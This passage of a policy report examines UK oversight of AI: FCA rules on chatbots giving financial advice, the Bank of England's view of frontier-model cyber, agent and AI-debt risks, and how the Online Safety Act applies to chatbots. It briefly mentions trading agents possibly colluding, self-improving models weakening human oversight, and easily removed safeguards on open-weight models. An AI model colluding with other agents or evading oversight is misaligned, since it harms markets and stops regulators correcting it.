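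The fourth exchange has one extra safeguard. If the old pension includes guaranteed benefits worth more than £30,000, the scheme must check that the customer has taken advice from an authorised adviser, not just a chatbot, before it transfers the money.

### What a misled customer can do

Suppose the user in the fourth exchange loses £15,000 because the chatbot overlooked a bonus that her old pension would have paid at retirement. If a regulated adviser had made the same mistake, she could complain to the firm, which would normally have eight weeks to reply. She could then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision would bind the firm if she accepted it. Awards can exceed £400,000. If the firm had gone bust, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme could generally pay up to £85,000. She could also sue, because FCA rules require an adviser's recommendation to be suitable and the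 Act lets private individuals claim for losses when a firm breaks those rules.

If she relied on the chatbot, she cannot use the ombudsman or the compensation scheme. She could try to claim under her contract with the developer, but it probably includes a warning against relying on the answers and a limit on the developer's liability. Consumer law can override unfair terms, and it requires a trader to provide a paid service with reasonable care and skill. It is less certain how that standard applies to text generated by a model, and a user of a free version may have weaker rights. She could also sue for negligence, but a prominent disclaimer would make it harder to show that the developer had accepted responsibility for the advice.

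Mills acknowledged that consumer law may sometimes provide redress outside the regulatory perimeter. He cited a 2025 paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, for the finding that consumer law's effectiveness can depend on context and that the law may need further scrutiny and reform.

Under section 27 of the Act, if a customer makes an agreement with an authorised firm because of what an unauthorised adviser illegally said or did, they may also be able to cancel it and recover their money from the firm. In 2021 the Court of Appeal applied this to a pension company, now called Options, in a case brought by a lorry driver named Russell Adams. An unauthorised introducer based in Spain had persuaded him to move his pension and invest in storage units.

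If a court decided that a chatbot's developer had given unauthorised advice, the user might have a similar claim against the pension company that accepted her transfer. The court can still uphold her agreement with the company if that would be fair, and it must consider whether the company knew about the unauthorised advice. The company would have a good argument that it did not know she had consulted a chatbot.

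In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026, only 40% correctly said there was no formal route to redress after advice from a general-purpose AI tool, according to EconoTimes.

### The Mills Review

That survey was part of the research for the Mills Review, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. He drew on 140 written submissions, as well as focus groups and meetings with companies, consumer groups and regulators in Britain and abroad.

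Mills found the overall regulatory framework sound. Companies wanted to know how to interpret the existing rules and did not ask for different ones. None argued for changing how the Senior Managers Regime holds people accountable. This is useful evidence, but companies had little reason to ask for more duties. Mills was also judging his own employer's approach, including the Consumer Duty, which he says he was proud to help build.

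He was more worried about companies outside the framework, and warned that general-purpose tools could shape financial decisions and competition "without clear oversight". To show where the rules might not work well, he used a scale of five human roles. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant receives its recommendations but makes the decision. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer watches it act within agreed limits.

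| Area of regulation | Role at which Mills first sees a pressure point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory perimeter | Consultant | Personal recommendations from unregulated tools resemble regulated activity |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Approver | Continuous, adaptive recommendations resemble regulated advice |
| Operational resilience | Approver | A fault at one provider could disrupt many firms |
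| Senior Managers Regime | Observer | Firms struggle to show that a person had meaningful control |
| Consumer Duty | Observer | Firms struggle to show good outcomes and real consent when AI keeps making decisions |

Chatbots have already reached the stage at which the regulatory perimeter first comes under pressure. A user who asks which fund to buy and then decides for herself is in the consultant role. Mills's finding that the framework is sound therefore applies better to a bank using AI than to a developer whose chatbot recommends investments.

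About 26% of consumers in his research trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. One in five, which the FCA equates to 11 million adults, were open to AI making decisions for them within goals they had set, especially on debt, pensions and investments. These figures reflect what people think they would do, and some who said yes to AI making decisions might hesitate to connect it to their savings.

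Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. **Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter.** Review the use of general-purpose models outside it, then change the guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.
2. **Strengthen coordination and oversight across the system.** Work more closely with other authorities, including the AI Security Institute, and plan a joint response to AI failures that affect many firms.
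3. **Monitor the move to autonomous AI and adapt the rules.** Clarify how accountability and consumer protection apply as people hand over more decisions. The law firm Freshfields (2026) expects the FCA to focus on whether firms' governance keeps pace with their use of AI.
4. **Scale up the AI Lab.** Build the FCA's ability to assess the models and systems used in finance.
5. **Lay the foundations for agentic finance.** Develop a trusted way to show which customer an AI agent represents and what that customer has allowed it to do.
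6. **Supervise with AI.** Use AI tools to look for problems across many firms at once, while human supervisors decide when to intervene.
7. **Develop a public-interest AI service.** Give people access to trustworthy AI guidance about money.

He also suggested that the FCA might ask for new powers in the longer term. One option was a more direct role in the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can designate an activity and let the FCA make rules for anyone who does it, without requiring full authorisation. Another was direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which already covers a developer that falsely advertises its chatbot as a regulated adviser. The CMA has those powers and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

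### What the FCA has done since

Mills wanted the perimeter review finished within three to six months, which means between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. It should examine how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and lawyers should look at the business test, financial promotions and the line between advice and guidance.

In her October speech, Rusu said the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes does not name the seventh, so it is unclear whether the perimeter review is among the six. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Moving the perimeter normally requires a Treasury order, which is a form of legislation.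 If the FCA keeps to this position, a review will most likely lead to new guidance or no change.

For now, the FCA is asking developers to add disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial guidance. Rusu has called for these to be "clear, proportionate and consistent" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The FCA set no deadline, and if general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, it has no obvious power to require the disclaimers.

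Disclaimers could correct the belief that the FCA regulates chatbots, though people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Disclaimers don't settle the legal question, because section 19 depends on what a company does, regardless of what it calls the result. They may also protect the developer more than the user if the user later sues.

The FCA was firmer in its November guidance on agents. According to Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026), the FCA warned that calling yourself a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Besides investing, Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) mentions borrowing and payments as areas where an agent could bring its developer into the scope of regulation.

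According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may come to need it later. If a developer launches an agent that only compares savings accounts, its legal position could therefore change when it adds a feature that buys funds. The FCA is already talking to companies that want to offer personal agents to British consumers.

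None of these reports mentions enforcement against a chatbot provider. The FCA rarely announces investigations, so it could be investigating one privately. But a case about ordinary chatbot answers would be awkward, because a developer accused of giving illegal investment advice could point out that the FCA had publicly said general-purpose chatbots were outside its remit.

If the FCA decided that a developer had broken section 19 or section 21, it could ask the High Court to order the developer to stop and to compensate people who had lost money, without having to bring a criminal prosecution. These powers cover unauthorised companies, so they would apply directly to the model developer.

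### Whether to widen the perimeter

The main argument for widening the perimeter is that customers need protection from bad advice wherever it comes from. The user who moved her pension is £15,000 worse off whether the advice came from an adviser or a chatbot. She may also not have known she was giving up her right to go to the ombudsman.

Since 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer "targeted support", which means suggestions designed for groups of customers with similar characteristics. They complained to Mills that they still cannot offer the kind of personal help a chatbot gives without following the full advice rules. A bank might therefore be limited to telling a customer what people like her often do, even though an unregulated chatbot can tell her exactly what to buy.

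Mills also warned that developers might start earning money by steering users towards particular companies, through referrals, paid placement and preferential routing. Britain banned commission on most new retail investment advice at the end of 2012 because it gave advisers a reason to recommend whatever paid them best. Chatbots could bring that conflict of interest back, and it would be harder to remove once developers depended on the income.

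One argument against prosecuting developers or imposing heavy costs on them over a few bad answers is that they might block financial questions altogether, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose the most. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in accounts paying low interest. A chatbot that explains this to someone with £3,000 in savings could do a lot of good.

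Authorisation is also a poor fit for a general tool, because it would impose capital requirements, approved managers and continuing FCA supervision on a company for which investment questions may be a tiny part of the business. More broadly, UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, warned against adding regulation and guidance on AI agents before regulators understood the technology well enough. Its members have an interest in the matter, since they would have to follow many of those rules.

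Evidence of harm is also limited so far. The surveys show widespread use and serious misunderstanding about redress, but not how much money people have lost or whether they would have done better without a chatbot. Mills proposed that the FCA collect evidence of harm and base any intervention on it.

The evidence justifies finishing the perimeter review on time and publishing the legal reasoning, because neither developers nor users can tell from the FCA's short statements why the law does not cover the third exchange. The evidence does not yet justify requiring every developer of a general chatbot to get authorisation.

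Paid recommendations deserve earlier action because the conflict of interest is well known from the days when financial advisers earned commission. The FCA could start by explaining when a paid placement in a chatbot's answer counts as a financial promotion. If that left a gap, the Treasury could use the Designated Activities Regime to let the FCA set rules for paid recommendations alone, so that developers could still offer chatbots that explain ISAs without needing a licence.

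## How the Bank of England handles risks from frontier models

The Bank of England's main concern about AI is that it could disrupt payments, markets or lending across the country. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) described four ways this could happen. Banks and insurers could rely on AI for core decisions, traders could use it in markets, a shared AI supplier could fail, and criminals could use AI in cyber attacks. Later that year the FPC also began warning that investors might have put too much money into AI companies.

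### Faster and cheaper cyber attacks

Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software. A bank that finds one has to confirm that it is real, work out which systems it affects, get a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything else. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. An AI model that finds flaws quickly helps both sides, but most of the defenders' work comes after a flaw is found.

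The FPC set out the evidence in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). In tests by the AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a problem that takes a human expert about 12 hours. The latest models also completed both of the institute's harder simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had done. Nobody was defending those networks, so the results did not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded bank. The Bank warned firms not to assume that this limit would last.

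Defenders were finding far more faults too. By 22 May Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software, and had reported 1,596 of them to its maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. This is good for security, but the Bank pointed out that banks will have to install many more fixes, and a rushed fix can cause an outage even without an attack.

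Developers restrict access to their most capable models, which gives defenders some time. The Bank cited evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind. The safeguards on open-weight models are often easy to remove.

The FPC considered three scenarios, which are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Scenario | What happens | Main danger to finance |
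|---|---|---|
| Best case | Defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead of attackers | Constant patching, outages caused by the fixes, and dependence on a few AI suppliers |
| Middle case | Large firms adapt, but smaller firms and suppliers do so unevenly | An attack or emergency shutdown at a shared supplier affects several firms at once |
| Worst case | Attackers quickly get much better models and firms adapt too slowly | Unfixed weaknesses pile up, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement |

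Financial firms were already worried about cyber attacks before developers announced the latest frontier models. In the Bank's survey of systemic risks for the first half of 2026, taken before those announcements, 82% of respondents put cyber attack among their top five risks and 26% called it the biggest.

### Many firms relying on the same model

Shared models can cause problems even without an attacker. Suppose several large lenders use the same model to assess borrowers, and it underestimates how many small builders will go bust. They would all lend too much to builders and then lose money at the same time. Each lender might think it had spread its risks well, because it could not see that its competitors were making the same mistake.

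Using AI for defence could increase this dependence. If most banks use the same few models to find and fix weaknesses, losing one model would leave many of them exposed at the same time. *When machines attack*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, adds that a supplier's policy decision could have the same effect as a breakdown, and that the effects could spread across borders.

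The Bank has less evidence on this risk than on cyber attacks, because its surveys with the FCA do not show how many large banks use the same model for the same job. In her April *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote that firms did not yet seem to be using generative AI or agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but she expected the risk to grow, "potentially rapidly".

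### AI agents that react alike

In a hypothetical example, twenty investment funds each have an AI agent managing their portfolios. After bad news about a government's finances, every agent sells some of that government's bonds. The price falls, so the agents sell more. Funds that bought bonds with borrowed money then have to sell as well, to repay their lenders. Together, the agents have turned a modest fall into a crash, even though each did what its owner wanted.

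If millions of savers had AI agents that moved their deposits at the first sign of trouble, a bank could lose its funding before its managers or the Bank of England had time to respond.

In a speech on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading agents reacting in unison could make markets more volatile and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She also said that having a person check everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, warned in November that trading agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

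Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC's November assessment still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. The committee wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. Its view that use was limited seems reasonable, since only 2% of firms in the full October survey had agents with broad autonomy. But a few very large firms could move markets by themselves, so the low percentage is only partly reassuring.

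Payments raise a different difficulty because a payment system has to produce a definite result every time, while an AI model may respond differently to the same request. If an AI agent pays the wrong person, the bank needs to know which agent made the payment, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. The FPC found that liability and compensation remained unresolved. Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

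### Borrowed money behind the AI boom

AI could also harm the financial system through investment losses, even if no bank used the technology. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. If AI earns them less than they expect, their shares will fall and some lenders may lose money. Lenders could then lend less, or at higher rates, to businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

According to the July report, AI companies made up about half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. The index represents about half of the value of the world's listed shares, so AI companies accounted for roughly a quarter of that value.

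Technology companies' borrowing has also grown quickly. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle accounted for only 3% of outstanding investment-grade US dollar debt at the end of 2025, but by early May 2026 they had issued more than 15% of that year's new debt in the same market. In November 2025 the Bank estimated that AI-related bond issuance by the large technology firms would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

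The Bank worries that much of this debt lasts more than ten years, while a data centre may become outdated sooner if it cannot support the newest chips. It also worries that technology companies invest some of the money in AI developers, which spend it on those companies' products. This can make sales look healthier than demand from ordinary customers would justify.

There are reasons not to expect a crisis. Most of the five companies have high credit ratings, and investors readily bought their debt. In July the Bank saw little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, credited AI investment with helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

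### How the Bank's position changed during 2026

At the start of April, the Bank was mainly focused on how financial firms used AI. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos then made cyber attacks a more urgent concern. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that Bailey said on 14 April that central banks and regulators must quickly understand the model's implications. In a joint statement published by the FCA in May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told firms that frontier models could already outperform a skilled practitioner at some cyber tasks, and at lower cost.

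The statement also said that boards should understand the risk and pay to replace old systems, and that firms should fix weaknesses faster, know what outside software they depend on, limit access to their networks and practise recovering from an attack. The FPC strongly endorsed these steps in its July report. When MPs asked Bailey in July whether risks to the financial system had increased, he answered "an unambiguous yes", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

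Bailey also began to discuss the models themselves. In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), dated 9 July, he described some restriction of access to the most powerful models as an important part of managing the risk. Two weeks later, his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026) repeated the Bank's call for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment.

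Bailey took the message to the G20, a group of major economies, on 31 August. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyber attacks enough to undermine confidence across markets. His main request, according to the Financial Stability Board (2026), was for governments to support the safe and responsible release of models "as a priority". He also wanted financial firms and their critical suppliers to be able to recover from attacks.

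In an article published on 30 September, Bailey warned that models which improve themselves could reduce society's ability to oversee them and intervene (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). He called "rigorous model testing", both before and after deployment, a sensible place to start. A formal regulatory framework might emerge later, but he did not think it should come first.

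Bailey's approach of testing first and legislating later lets testers start now, whereas legislation may take years. The results would also help lawmakers decide what to regulate. But testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results, and if the tests are voluntary, the developer decides whether to act.

By 26 November the FPC was concerned about controlling AI as well as its misuse. In the Bank of England's second *Financial Stability Report* of the year (2026), it wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. Aligning an agent means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. The committee also noted further progress in open-weight models and judged that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability.

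### The information-sharing forum and other help for defenders

The Bank's website hosts the work of a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum. One of its articles, the Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, covers the practical side of "harness engineering", which lets cyber defenders use a frontier model in a controlled way. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, limits what it can access and handles its output. A bank's harness might, for example, let a model read a copy of the bank's payment code and suggest fixes, but prevent it from changing the live system.

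This kind of advice is useful because access to a powerful model does not by itself make a bank safer. Without a good harness, the model might produce thousands of false alarms or make a change that takes a service offline. Smaller firms would probably benefit most from published designs because they have fewer specialists.

The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs with the trade association UK Finance, gives more general guidance. It brought firms, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute together in May, held an online briefing on frontier AI and issued guidance in June. Its AI taskforce had earlier published a model for dividing security duties between AI suppliers and financial firms. Neither the forum nor the group can make a developer adopt its advice.

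### Stress tests and simulations

The Treasury Committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests in January. The nearest published result is a scenario that Bank staff ran for the July report, in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had hoped. It has these main assumptions and results:

- American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters.
- The extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points.
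- The dollar weakens persistently.
- UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive corporate credit accounts for about half of the effect and lower share prices for about 36%.

The staff compared this scenario's effects on the economy with those in two earlier stress tests, from 2024 and 2025, instead of testing each bank against it separately. They found that the earlier tests had covered a shock at least as bad, and UK banks had come through both.

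This is encouraging, but the scenario assumes that the crash happens largely by itself and that the markets for American and British government debt keep working well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had not worked well. The FPC worries most that several things will go wrong together. A fall in AI shares during a major cyber attack would be a harder test than this scenario.

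Work on cyber tests was less advanced. In July Bailey told MPs that the Bank was still working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests, including the FPC's system-wide exercises. He wanted the tests to focus more on attacks that hit many firms at once or spread through their suppliers. The resilience group's AI taskforce has published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools, which firms can already use to rehearse their response.

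The Bank is working with the London innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulation of trading agents. Agents based on large language models manage portfolios in an artificial market so that central banks can watch how they behave. Breeden suggested that such work could also explore whether giving agents different goals would make them less likely to trade in unison. The results will depend on how closely the artificial market resembles a real one, where agents trade alongside people and older computer programs.

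### What the FPC can order

The FPC's job includes the "taking of action to remove or reduce systemic risks", according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025). Parliament gave the committee its tools after the 2008 financial crisis, and they still reflect the main problem at that time, which was that banks had borrowed too much and held too little capital to absorb their losses.

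| Tool | Who has to respond | Possible use against an AI risk | Effect on a model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countercyclical capital buffer, which the FPC sets itself | Banks | Provide a cushion against losses if AI shares and debts fall | None |
| Direction to the PRA or the FCA | The regulator, which must apply the measure to regulated firms | Limit banks' borrowing relative to their capital | None |
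| Recommendation to the PRA or the FCA | The regulator, which may have to comply or explain why not | Make banks keep a tested alternative to their main AI model | Indirect, through its contracts with banks |
| Recommendation to the Treasury | Ministers, who can refuse | Move the regulatory perimeter or designate a supplier | None unless ministers or Parliament act |
| Recommendation to anyone else | Nobody is bound to comply | Urge a developer to delay a release | Public pressure only |

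The capital buffer is the most useful of these against an AI crash. In July the FPC kept it at 2% of banks' risk-weighted assets, a measure of their lending and investments that counts riskier ones more heavily. In a downturn the committee can lower the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Capital is much less help if a cyber attack stops payments, because a solvent bank may still be unable to pay out wages.

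The FPC can give directions only on measures the Treasury has specified, and none of these covers the testing of AI models. Even if the Treasury added a measure about AI, the FPC would have to direct the PRA or the FCA to apply it to a class of regulated firms, so it would not apply to a developer without authorisation.

Recommendations can cover much more. The FPC could recommend that the PRA require large banks to prove they can rebuild their systems from scratch after an attack, or to keep a basic backup service ready. The Bank was considering both ideas in July. The PRA could write such rules for banks, but a recommendation would not give it new power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

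The FPC's best way to reach a model developer, though also the slowest, is to advise the Treasury to bring a new activity, such as model training, inside the regulatory perimeter. Regulated activities generally have to relate to investments or other property, with a few exceptions such as running a financial benchmark, so the Treasury might struggle to add model training by order. Parliament would then have to change the Act. The FPC could also recommend designating a developer as a critical third party, but that would cover only its services to the financial sector.

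If the AI Security Institute told the Bank that a model due for release next week could hack into well-defended banks, the FPC could warn the public and the PRA could tell banks to prepare. Ministers could ask the developer to wait, but the FPC has no power to order a delay.

### What the Bank relies on instead

The Bank depends on other organisations for most of what it knows about frontier models. The AI Security Institute tests them, and the National Cyber Security Centre provides intelligence about attacks. The Bank also talks directly to leading developers. These sources give it good technical advice, but only while developers choose to give the institute access to their models.

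International bodies help with a problem that no British regulator can solve alone. A model released in California can help criminals attack a bank in London, and Bailey told the G20 that these risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The FSB has drawn up 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, on subjects such as management oversight, testing and incidents. They are not binding and apply to the firms that use models rather than the companies that train them.

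The Bank also co-chairs the G7's Cyber Expert Group with the US Treasury. In July the group planned to expand and speed up its work on AI. The group cannot give orders to developers either, but it gives the Bank a regular way to raise its concerns with the American government. That government showed in June that it could force a developer to withdraw a model, so in an emergency, asking it to act might do more to stop a dangerous release than any of the FPC's formal powers.

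## Deciding whether a chatbot falls under the Online Safety Act

Unlike the Bank of England, Ofcom can give binding orders to an AI developer if the developer runs a service that the Online Safety Act covers. The Act covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography, but it has no category for chatbots. The internet lawyer Graham Smith notes in *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?* that the Act's only express mention of AI concerns technology that companies use to identify content and profile users.

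Ofcom first explained how it would apply these categories to chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* of November 2024. It had just learned that users of one platform had built chatbots imitating real children who had died. Ofcom published a shorter explainer, *AI chatbots and online regulation*, in December 2025. On 3 February 2026, during the controversy over xAI's chatbot Grok, it published a statement on the limits of its powers.

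According to that statement, a chatbot falls outside regulation only if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot with any one of these capabilities can fall under the Act if it also has sufficient links with the United Kingdom. Even then, the Act may not cover everything the chatbot produces, and most of the legal uncertainty is about which answers it covers.

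### Can users encounter each other's content?

Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service is user-to-user if it has a feature that lets one user encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared there. It does not matter whether anybody uses the feature or how much of the content is shared. A chatbot with group chats is therefore a user-to-user service even if nearly everyone talks to it alone.

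The Act exempts some services, including those whose only user content is email, text messages or live one-to-one calls, and tools that a business uses internally. A bank's private chatbot for its own staff would normally be exempt.

*Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor, compares two companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. On Replika, each user talks only to their own companion, so the firm likens it to a game without other players and thinks it is not a user-to-user service. Girlfriend GPT lets users share the characters they create, so it probably is one. The firm adds that whether a user intends to share content is irrelevant, because other users can encounter private conversations if the app makes them visible.

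### Does it search several websites or databases?

A search service is an internet service that is, or includes, a search engine. Part 12 of the Act defines a search engine as something that lets a person search more than one website or database. A shop's chatbot that looks up products only on the shop's own website does not qualify. Ofcom reads the definition as also excluding a chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training, because it does not search anything when it responds.

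Ofcom's open letter gives the example of someone asking a chatbot a health question. If the chatbot fetches live results from health advice websites and patient forums, it is a search service.

The definition is harder to apply to developers that buy their search results from another company, because a service does not "include" a search engine if the person who controls the search engine does not control the rest of the service. The developer could argue that it is only a customer of the search engine. Ofcom could reply that the developer is running its own search engine, because the chatbot decides what to look for, selects from the results and presents them to the user. Winston Taylor considers the question unresolved. According to MLex, Ofcom has admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT are in a grey area, and in November 2025 Mark Bunting, an Ofcom official, described the regulator's approach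 as "case by case".

### Can it produce pornographic content?

Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to services that publish or display their own pornography, rather than pornography that users post. The Act defines pornographic content as content that can reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. Section 79 expressly includes pornography that an automated tool generates in response to a prompt, even if only the person who typed the prompt can see it. A chatbot can therefore fall under Part 5 even if nobody uses it to share content or search.

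Part 5 of the Act excludes content that consists only of text. A companion app that sends sexually explicit messages to a 13-year-old comes under Part 5 only if it also produces pornographic images, video or audio. This exception is not obvious from Ofcom's short test, which is whether a chatbot can generate pornographic content.

The short test also differs slightly from Part 5 of the Act, which covers services that publish or display pornography, not all those that could. A developer can take its service out of Part 5 by stopping the model from making such material, for instance with keyword blockers, according to a law firm's blog post, Inside Global Tech's *Ofcom Explains How the UK Online Safety Act Will Apply* (2025). The position is less clear if a few users get round the blocks. The service has then displayed pornography, but Ofcom might reasonably treat a rare failure differently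 from a product that makes such images on request.

### Does it have enough links with the United Kingdom?

A service has the necessary links if it has a significant number of UK users or if the United Kingdom is one of its target markets. The Act does not say how many users are "significant". Providers of the best-known chatbots would have trouble denying these links.

A user-to-user or search service also qualifies if people in the United Kingdom can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its user-generated or search content poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. Ofcom can use this rule against a small foreign forum, but not against a small foreign pornography generator with no user-to-user or search features, because Part 5 has no equivalent rule.

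Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, said in a written answer that more than 100,000 services are in scope of the Online Safety Act, including many with chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2025).

### The duties that follow

The duties depend on how the service comes within the Act.

| Type of service | Illegal content | Child safety | Age checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-to-user | Assess the risks, take proportionate steps to prevent the most serious illegal content, and remove illegal content quickly | If children are likely to use the service, assess the risks to them and protect them from harmful content | Highly effective checks if the service allows the most harmful kinds of content, such as pornography |
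| Search | Assess the risks and reduce the chance that users encounter illegal content in or through search results | The same kind of duties, applied to search results | May form part of the protection for children |
| Provider of its own pornography (Part 5) | None | None beyond the age checks | Highly effective checks, with a written record and a public summary |

A service that fits more than one description must meet all the corresponding duties, as Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* explains. A user-to-user service must also update its risk assessment before making any significant change, according to the law firm Katten's note *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026). Adding an image generator to a social network would be such a change.

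User-to-user and search services must also assess whether children are likely to use them. In *Age checks to protect children online*, Ofcom expected most services to conclude that children are likely to use them, unless they already had highly effective age checks and could prove it. A general chatbot with live search could not avoid the child safety duties just by stating in its terms that users must be adults.

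The Part 5 duty is much narrower. It protects children who might see pornography but not the people shown in it. A website that makes fake nude pictures of real women could comply with Part 5 by checking that all its customers are over 18, though some of them might be committing crimes. The website would owe duties about illegal content only if it had user-to-user or search features.

### Why AI-made content counts as user content

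If a user generates a fake intimate picture on his laptop of a colleague and posts it on a social network, the network has to treat it like a real photograph. Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content generated or shared by a user includes content made with "software or an automated tool applied by the user". The picture need not come from the network's own AI tool. This makes sense because a platform can limit the spread of a harmful image without knowing how it was made.

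The Act also treats some bots as users. A bot counts if the platform does not control it and its functions include interacting with user-generated content. A fraudster's AI account on a social network would qualify, so the platform has to deal with the account's posts as it does with posts by human users.

A platform's own bot does not count as a user, so Winston Taylor doubts whether the bot's output triggers the platform's duties. This could have been a difficulty for Ofcom in the case of Grok's account on X. But when a person asks Grok to alter a photograph and the result appears in a public thread, that person has arguably applied an automated tool. Where the Act separates user content from the provider's own, it treats anything that fits both descriptions as user content. There is more doubt about posts that a platform's bot writes without a user's request.

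Illegality can be harder to establish for AI text than for AI images. Many crimes require intention or dishonesty, and the Act does not explain whose state of mind matters when a chatbot writes the text. This could matter for a threat or a fraudulent offer that no human planned, but it makes little difference for sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess even if they are artificial.

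### Seven services classified

The table applies Ofcom's test to seven kinds of service. "Nudification" means using AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. A programming interface lets other companies send requests to a model from their own software, so their customers may never deal with the model's developer.

| Service | In scope? | Reasons and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | Yes | X is a user-to-user service, and users can see and share what Grok makes. Posts that no user requested are a doubtful case. |
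| Standalone Grok | In part | Ofcom found that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The age-check duty applies if Grok displays pornographic images. Any live search could bring in other duties. |
| General chatbot with live web search | Yes, on Ofcom's reading | It searches more than one website. It is doubtful who controls a bought-in search engine and how much of each answer counts as search content. |
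| The same chatbot with search off | Depends on who turned it off | If the developer removes search for everyone, the service is outside the Act unless it allows sharing or makes pornography. If one user turns it off, the service stays in scope, but that user's private answers probably do not. |
| Companion app whose users share characters | Yes | Users can encounter characters made by others. It is doubtful whether the Act covers everything a character says in a private chat. |
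| Nudification site | Yes, if its images are pornographic | Part 5 requires age checks. The illegal content duties apply only if the site also has user-to-user or search features, such as a shared gallery. |
| Model supplied only through a programming interface | Probably not | The company that builds an app on the model normally provides the regulated service. It is doubtful whether Part 5 could apply to a developer whose interface returns pornographic images. |

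The law firm Simmons & Simmons agrees in its article *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) that Grok on X is clearly in scope. Ofcom had opened an investigation into X that January.

Lawyers disagree more about standalone Grok. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an article by the law firm CMS, treats it as wholly outside the Act because it has no user-to-user or search element. In its February statement, however, Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography, which it could not do if the Act did not apply at all. The law lecturer Cody Rei-Anderson (2026) argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that the pornography duties certainly apply, since Grok's terms of service allow users to generate pornography. His view fits the wording of Part 5 better than CMS's does.

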